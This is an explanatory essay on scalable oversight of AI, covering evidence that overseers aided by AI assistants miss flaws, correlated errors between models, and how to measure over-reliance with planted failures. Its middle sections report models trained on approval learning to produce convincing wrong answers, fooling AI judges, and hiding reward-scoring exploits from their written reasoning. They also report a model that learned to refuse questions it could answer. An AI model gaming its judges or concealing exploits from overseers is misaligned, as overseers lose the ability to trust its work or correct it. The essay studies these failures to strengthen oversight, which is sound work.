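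In a debate, the equivalent of missing a flaw is for the honest debater not to raise the decisive point. Michael and colleagues found that this happened in 46% of the human debates they examined in which the judge was wrong. They do not report how often it happened when the judge was right, so the chance that a judge will notice the point without prompting is unknown. The studies by Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues report how often judges were right after a debate, but not how often they were right when the honest side argued badly.

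The debate experiments also leave out the harder case where neither debater argues for the correct answer, because the researchers always assigned one debater to defend it. Two copies of a model that share a blind spot might argue for different wrong answers, or agree on one, in which case the judge would hear no objection.

Researchers could measure this directly by planting flaws and controlling which ones the AI mentions. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a related design in which 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then again with AI scores, 26 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A similar test of an AI critic could remove some correct complaints from its list, then compare how often people given the shortened list find those flaws with how often people without a list do.

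## Do these findings carry over to the supervision of very capable AI systems?

Radiologists, lawyers and auditors mostly check things that no AI produced. People who oversee a capable AI system check one model's work with another model's help, and their approval may be used to train the model they are checking. Because of these differences, evidence from those professions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about scalable oversight.

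### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

An AI assistant may miss a language model's mistakes if both learned from similar text, especially if the same company built them. This problem does not arise in the same way when software is used to detect tumours, because a tumour does not resemble the software.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. An assistant that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking reinforces that mistake, whereas even a different wrong answer would create a disagreement that may prompt the overseer to look closer.

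Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more often than chance would predict. They also measured how similar two models' ordinary writing was by testing how much one model's text helped a program compress the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. A developer could therefore reduce shared errors by choosing an assistant unlike the supervised model, but probably could not eliminate them.

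The most capable assistants may share the most errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, and also that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

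In the example that introduced the break-even condition, reviewers who caught 70% of failures alone gained 12 points from an aid that flagged 80% of them. The same reviewers would lose 8 points with an assistant that shares so many of the model's blind spots that it flags only 30%. The evidence from professional settings therefore overstates the benefit for AI supervision, because a hospital's software has no special tendency to miss the cancers that the hospital happens to see.

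Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews. The errors were planted, so there was no particular reason to expect the model that wrote the material to miss them. A developer who tests an assistant only on planted errors may therefore overestimate how many of the supervised model's own mistakes it will flag.

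### Training that rewards convincing mistakes

Unlike the cancers radiologists look for, a model can change in response to what reviewers overlook if its training rewards answers they approve. Auditing is the closest professional parallel, since managers who commit fraud have a strong incentive to choose methods they expect auditors to miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. Reviewers then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely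 improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

A later critique weakens this evidence considerably. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the automatic judge in the story task had no access to the stories. In more than 85% of examples, the model itself was given too little of the story to work out the answer, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They still think the risk is plausible.

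Later experiments show the effect more clearly, but with AI judges in place of people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those judgements. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The new mistakes also fooled models from other companies. A panel of three models, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

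Zhou derives a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

The gap can't exceed 1 − *a*, because *f* is at most 1. Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning at length, which kept accuracy near 20% and allowed a gap of up to 80 points, and the measured gap was 73.5. When the model could reason and got about 84% of problems right, the gap was under 9 points. Better models therefore leave less room for inflated approval, but the judge still accepted 54% of that model's wrong answers after training. If those rare mistakes are the dangerous ones, a small gap is weak evidence that supervision is working.

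Adding judges does not seem to solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against the average verdict of four evaluators still came up with faulty reasoning that most of them endorsed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), answers that fooled one company's larger judges also partly fooled another company's model, but answers that fooled the smallest judge hardly fooled it.

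In Zhou's experiments, making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and training on these stricter verdicts kept the share at zero. Under this method, a wrong answer passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the share cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. That protection is much weaker for an overseer of very capable AI. A judge that can solve only 30% of the problems could accept as many as 70% of the wrong answers, particularly if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

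The effect of a reviewer's mistake also depends on whether it is part of a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other models as judges. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that question, but little of the effect carried over to new questions. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The trained model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this loss. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused a similar loss.

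Scattered mistakes by overseers may therefore do little harm in training, but consistently missing the same kind of flaw could affect a whole category of behaviour. An assistant that never flags one kind of flaw could cause every overseer to miss it. This is an extrapolation, because the error that spread in this experiment was rejecting right answers, whereas overseers who rely too much on an assistant approve wrong ones.

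Training can also hide the evidence that overseers read. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs that the model was exploiting the scoring system rose by 26%, and the share of such exploits that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with these exploits fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better.

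The evidence from professionals is too optimistic on this point as well. Most of it concerns failures that just happen to be hard to see, but training an AI system could produce failures that are hard to see because reviewers missed similar ones before.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, change dozens of files and act on its own results before anyone reads them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied the supervision of such work on a small scale by asking 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that the supplied checks caught in two, and made an error that the checks missed in two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

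Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply accepted the agent's work. The researchers traced how far each review of a silent defect got:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
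|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code. The largest drop was between the number who checked at all and the number who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Telling people to be more careful might only lead them to run the example again. A critic that prompted them to check refunds could help a great deal, but it would first have to identify refunds as a possible problem.

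An organisation would have trouble spotting these lapses from the outside. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and watches that recorded their pulse, but neither measure reliably predicted whether they would fix a defect. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, although fixing a defect itself takes time. They were nearly as confident after misses as after successes.

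A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence at best.

No group in the experiment worked without the agent, so it cannot show how many of these misses the agent caused. The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Real projects are much longer, and reviewers who must work out which of 50 files to read would probably do worse.

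Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They point out that an agent can delete files, expose private data or move money while it works, so a correct judgement may come too late. Agents therefore stop to ask for permission, and people who receive many requests start approving them without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Several of Dissanayake's participants made the same assumption.

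The claim that oversight erodes skill has weaker support. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they catch fewer errors. In colonoscopy, one before-and-after study found a decline in unaided detection, but a later trial did not. Among Dissanayake's 36 participants, a small sample, those who often used AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. Skill mattered more than frequency of use, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%.

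Evidence from professionals such as radiologists overstates how well people would supervise AI agents, because agents do long stretches of work and act quickly. A radiologist examines a few images of one patient, and nothing is done to the patient until the radiologist has decided.

### Measuring over-reliance without an answer key

A missed cancer often shows up within a few years, but a security hole in approved code may never be discovered. If an overseer approves faulty work, the record looks the same whether they searched hard or trusted the assistant. In normal use, overseers could be missing a large share of the failures they would once have caught, and the approval statistics would show no problem.

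A developer can measure the loss by planting known failures in some of the work, running the assistant on them and selecting the ones it misses. One group of overseers then reviews that work with the assistant's help, and a comparable group reviews it unaided. The difference in how often the two groups catch these failures is the *l* in the break-even condition. The same comparison on the planted failures that the assistant flags gives *g*.

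By the usual statistical standards, each group needs to judge about 90 planted failures to distinguish a drop in detection from 70% to 50% from random variation. If one item in 100 contains a planted failure, the two groups need about 18,000 reviews in total. A large team could do that many in the course of its work, but a single overseer would rarely do enough to be measured individually.

Airport security has used planted failures for years. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether they found the fake. Evans and colleagues similarly hid cancers in a hospital's normal workload. Planting failures also makes them less rare, which may keep people searching. Immediate feedback might help too. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects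 they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase.

Planting realistic failures is harder for AI developers than for airports, which know roughly what a gun looks like. The failures that matter most in a very capable system may be ones that nobody has thought of or has the skill to construct. Overseers might also learn to recognise the planted failures and search for those instead of real ones, which would raise detection rates without improving safety. Planting failures also carries some risk. Someone must record every planted fault and remove it before the code reaches users, and before an overseer's mistaken approval enters the training data. If an agent acts immediately, developers could plant failures safely only in a closed test environment.

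Having overseers regularly review work without the assistant shows whether they still find the failures they used to find. This is less useful for work that people cannot judge alone. Random checks of work that the assistant never flagged can reveal kinds of failures that nobody thought to plant. The checker needs much more time than the original overseer, or different tools, since a second quick look would tend to miss the same things. As with elusion samples in legal review, the failure rate among unflagged items can be low even when the assistant has missed most of the failures.

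Zhou also compared the judge's approval rate with true accuracy, using a set of correct answers that the judge never saw and that played no part in training. If approval rises and accuracy does not, training is producing more convincing mistakes. A developer could make the same comparison with human overseers, but only on tasks with answers that someone can verify. A capable model may also behave differently on tasks that look like tests.

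All of these results need to be split by type of failure as well as by whether the assistant was right. An overall rate can completely hide the loss of one category, as the model that stopped naming former capitals shows. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study performance across many tasks and then retrain or redesign the system. Over-reliance is nearly invisible in real time, so someone must be assigned to look for it across many tasks.

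### Where the professional evidence is too gloomy

Radiologists find most visible cancers unaided, so relying too much on an aid could make them miss many that they would otherwise catch. Overseers of very capable AI may have less to lose because they may catch few failures on their own. Suppose they would catch only 5% of failures alone, and an assistant flags 30% of failures, of which they confirm 80%. They would then catch 24% of failures, even if they stopped looking at anything the assistant didn't flag. By ignoring unflagged failures, they would lose at most the 5 percentage points they would have caught alone, which a weak assistant could easily make up.

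That is a real improvement, but overseers still miss 76% of the failures. The main danger is then that people trust the review too much. A developer who would have held back an unchecked model might release it because overseers had approved it, which could cause more harm than having no review.

Developers can also improve an AI assistant much faster than a hospital can improve its software or retrain its staff. They can run the assistant on millions of cases with known answers, find the kinds of failure it misses and train it on those. They can also compare several assistants and pick one whose mistakes differ from the supervised model's. These tests need failures like those the supervised model makes, and earlier versions of that model are a good source. But training an assistant on overseers' approval would risk teaching it to make convincing criticisms whether or not they are correct,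 just as it can teach a model to give convincing answers.

Developers can also choose what overseers see. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, showing raters quoted evidence raised their accuracy without the clear loss that came with showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict. For code, the equivalent is a failing test, which an overseer can run without having to trust the assistant's opinion. Dissanayake's participants missed most silent defects but readily noticed failures that a check exposed. An assistant that wrote failing tests for possible defects could make some silent ones visible, though the study did not try this, and defects the assistant missed would stay silent.
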